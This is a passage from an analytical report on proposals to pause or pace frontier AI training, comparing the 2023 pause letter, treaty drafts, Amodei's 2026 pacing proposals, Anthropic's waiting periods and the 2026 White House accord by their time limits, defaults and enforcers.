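In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The letter had no means of enforcing the pause, so training would continue if the companies ignored it. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

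In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models provide rich evidence about alignment, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

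This argument is good for alignment research but less convincing for governments, which could have used the time whatever the models were like. The European committee writing the AI Act's standards received its first request two months after the letter and still hadn't finished most of the standards in October 2026.

Treaty proposals have longer time horizons. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would start after a particular event rather than on a set date. A draft agreement from November 2025 would prevent the development of superintelligence until people can develop it safely, with no fixed end date.

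An open-ended prohibition has a default like version B after day 90, because the halt continues until someone finds that it is safe to resume. Nobody can defeat it by waiting for a date to pass, but the parties would have to keep supporting it indefinitely despite large drawbacks. The November 2025 proposal acknowledges that its agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the US lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information during verification. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

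### Pacing in place of a halt

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei used "pacing" to mean slowing down enough for developers to make their models safe and for outsiders to confirm it. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators with access similar to employees', that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that the United States then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, and the essay set no date for the other steps.

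*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf supports regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Supporters of pacing also disagree about how slow development would be. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that Dean Ball, who signed an open letter on pacing, describes a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

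The November essay came closer to a halt provision. Stanton reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and wants the government to be able to block a model's release or its training inside the company. This is version A, because training continues unless the government blocks it. Amodei also wants a clear administrative process for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. He did not propose that training stop if the process produced no decision.

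Amodei also suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. During it, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. The worked example also uses 90 days, but under B a developer can work freely until day 90 and then needs approval. Under Amodei's rule, it has to wait first and can then go ahead unless the agency has intervened. If the agency were slow, the restriction would therefore lapse. Slow officials could similarly have delayed the EU's high-risk duties until the long-stop dates under the Commission's rejected trigger.

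Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei called the shorter period an experiment that might grow.

Häggström calculated that a 14-day wait for each generation of AI would add only 84 days in total, if AI needs six more generations to escape human control and no progress happens during the waits. The same calculation for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone gives 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. That is close to the extra year or two he had hoped for in September, but the 14 days that Anthropic adopted would fall well short of it. In practice both waits would probably add less time, because developers could keep using their older models for research while they waited.

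Anthropic's other delays are also voluntary. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop entirely if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise has no defined threshold, and Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition was met.

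### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work and get problems fixed.

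The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The nearest thing to a deadline is an expectation that companies will resolve issues promptly, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord does not commit a company to stop training until it fixes a serious fault found by its auditor. In that respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which had both a publication date and a halt provision.

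Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The board could be the outside judge the accord lacks, but only if it had the power to give orders.

| Proposal | Time limit | Default if nobody acts | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | At least six months | Training continues | Governments, if companies refused |
| ControlAI's prohibition | 20 years | Prohibition lasts the full term, once adopted | Governments |
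| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Starts at dangerous capabilities | No restriction before then | Governments that join |
| Draft agreement, November 2025 | No end date | Prohibition continues, once adopted | Governments, with verification |
| Amodei, September 2026 | None | Training continues | Evaluators check; governments would back later steps |
| Amodei, November 2026: blocking power | None | Training continues | Government |
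| Amodei, November 2026: waiting period | 60 to 90 days per model | Restriction ends | Government agency |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per model | Restriction ends | Anthropic |
| White House accord | None | Training continues | None |

Congress may consider Amodei's proposals after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects Trump's administration to veto any regulation, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development.

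The president's veto makes a federal halt provision hard to pass, but it would also make the provision hard to repeal. Opponents would need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. The reporting duty Biden imposed had no such protection. A future Congress could still attach a delay to a bill the president wanted to sign for other reasons.
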